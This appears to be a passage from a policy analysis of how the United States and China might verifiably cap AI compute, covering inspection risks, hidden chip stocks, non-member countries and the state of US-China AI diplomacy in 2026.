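Some analysts think democracies should add compute rather than agree to limit it. In *The Compute Coalition*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue that the countries with the data centres will decide who controls AI and how people use it. They fear that authoritarian governments would use a lead for repression and military dominance. They also expect these governments to hide failures, which would make a catastrophic accident more likely.

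In one financial model, the United States and the United Arab Emirates are the most attractive places to build data centres. The American lead appears fragile because companies care most about how soon a data centre can start running. If American projects took a year longer, the United States would fall to fifth in the model, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. A cap that bound only the United States could therefore move a lot of construction abroad.

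This is a good argument against a one-sided cap, but a weaker one against a mutual cap, which would also stop China's stock of compute from growing. And if China fears an American breakout, faster American building gives it more reason to sabotage early. A government that trusts its own lead more than it trusts deterrence might accept the risk of sabotage.

A slowdown by one country could still have some effect on the other. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) uses game theory to explain why a unilateral slowdown does not work. The AI Futures Project is more hopeful, because American companies would have weaker models for Chinese companies to learn from and less worth stealing. But this is an argument for slowing research. In the worked example, if the United States froze only its chip stock, after three years China would have about a week of extra warning time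 and the United States would have none.

### What inspectors would reveal

Even a fair division would be worth little if neither country could check it. In their 2020 article *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that inspections often fail because the openness a state needs to prove its compliance can also show a rival what to attack or copy. If no level of inspection is both informative enough and safe enough, the two states keep arming, even though both would prefer a limit. Coe and Vaynman find this problem in Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War, the arms competition between the world wars, and the Cold War.

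The MIRI draft illustrates the difficulty because its register of clusters would also be a list of targets. Inspectors could demand a visit within 24 hours if they had credible concerns. The MIRI Technical Governance Team says a state moving towards superintelligence would face sanctions, then cyberattacks, then the seizure, disablement or, in extreme cases, destruction of its hardware.

A list of data centres partly helps deterrence, because the threat requires data centres that a rival can disable. But a rival could also use the list in a war over something else, such as Taiwan. China would have particular reason to worry, since it has far fewer chips to lose.

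How much more rivals would learn from inspections depends on what the inspectors check. Cottier and Bye worked out the layout and power capacity of the Horinger campus from satellite images and public sources, so the location of a large data centre is not much of a secret. Inspectors who counted chips would learn which buildings mattered most and how the cooling and power worked, but they would not need to see models or code. Inspectors who checked what the chips were calculating would come much closer to secrets worth copying. A cap on the number of chips may therefore be easier to accept than a limit on their use, at least for a government that fears theft more than attack.

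### Hidden chips under a low cap

The same hidden stock of chips matters more under a lower cap. The table shows how much 100,000 hidden H100-equivalents would add to the breakout in the worked example if a government could combine them with its permitted chips.

| Permitted stock | Hidden chips as a share of it | Time they would save |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10% | 26 days |
| 10 million | 1% | 7 hours |
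| 100 million | 0.1% | 4 minutes |

This is a small loss compared with what the low cap gains. With one million permitted chips and 100,000 hidden ones, a breakout would still take 323 days, compared with 63 days if a hundred million were permitted. The hidden chips alone would take almost eight years, whatever the cap.

Cheating on a cap could greatly change the balance between the United States and China. If they shared one million chips in their present ratio, the United States would have about 880,000 and China 120,000. An extra 100,000 would increase the American stock by about 11 percent and the Chinese stock by about 83 percent. China would therefore have more to gain from cheating, and the United States would probably demand stricter inspections in China than it accepted at home.

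Defenders of Plan A and of a stricter halt disagree about this danger. One of Plan A's authors worries more about a secret project after a halt, and imagines a world that has dismantled its chip supply chain and adapted to doing without it by 2040. In this scenario, talks on restarting AI drag on while a secret project with 100,000 chips has been improving its methods since 2030. The author supposes that the project has made its methods 10 to 100 times as efficient and is a few years from automating its own research. With such methods, the project would need between 29 and 289 days to complete the worked example's run.

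Supporters of a halt expect such a project to run short of both working chips and researchers. The MIRI Technical Governance Team would extend its research ban to work that people from member states do abroad, protect whistleblowers, and offer them asylum. The 2040 scenario says it isn't obvious which approach would work out better.

The answer seems to depend on whether governments could suppress research for a decade or more. If they could, 100,000 ageing chips would not be very dangerous. Otherwise, the hidden project would keep getting faster, and other countries would have little advanced AI to help them detect or counter it. A cap of tens of millions of chips largely avoids this problem, but a breakout would take much less time.

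### Countries outside the deal

The United States and China together have about 82 percent of the compute acquired since 2022. The other 18 percent would be about 9.5 million H100-equivalents, spread across many countries and owners. If the two governments froze their stocks and everyone else's kept growing 2.6-fold a year, the rest of the world would pass the United States in about a year and a half.

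That growth would need chips, and few countries can make them. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that by 2031 Europe will have about 5 percent of the world's compute, and other countries outside the United States and China about 11 percent. The MIRI Technical Governance Team points out that American companies design most AI chips, Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all of the processors, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. If the United States, China and their close allies agreed, nobody else could build up a large stock of chips for many years.

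MIRI's agreement would offer other countries access to monitored chips, technical help and a share of the monitoring costs. Countries that stayed out would lose their supply of chips, and members might refuse to import their AI services. These terms might persuade a country with few chips. They would be less likely to persuade the United Arab Emirates, which is attracting large data centres, or countries building their own AI because they no longer trust Washington. Chatham House advises American allies to avoid depending on AI systems they do not control.

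A treaty would need rules for two more loopholes. A member's companies could move researchers or projects to a country outside the agreement, and chips abroad could escape a ceiling that counted only those at home. Counting chips by owner would cover an American data centre in the Emirates, but the Emirati government might seize it in a crisis. A treaty would probably have to count chips held abroad against the ceiling of the owner's country and inspect them in the host country.

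### Where diplomacy stands

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November 2026. In September they agreed to hold an AI dialogue, which the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". It was due to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Bessent has since announced its launch, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). A working crisis line would be useful under any deterrence regime, since a rival could ask about a suspicious data centre before attacking it.

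Trump and Xi are still far apart on AI rules. *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control. Trump objected to global rules, which may not rule out a deal with China alone. Xi's appeal did not require China to give anything up, and there is no sign that he would accept a limit on Chinese chips.

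Chips remain one of the main disputes between the United States and China. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) quotes the consultant George Chen, who thinks farm trade is much easier to advance than AI or export controls and that early results on farm trade could build trust. The leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, a few weeks before their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.
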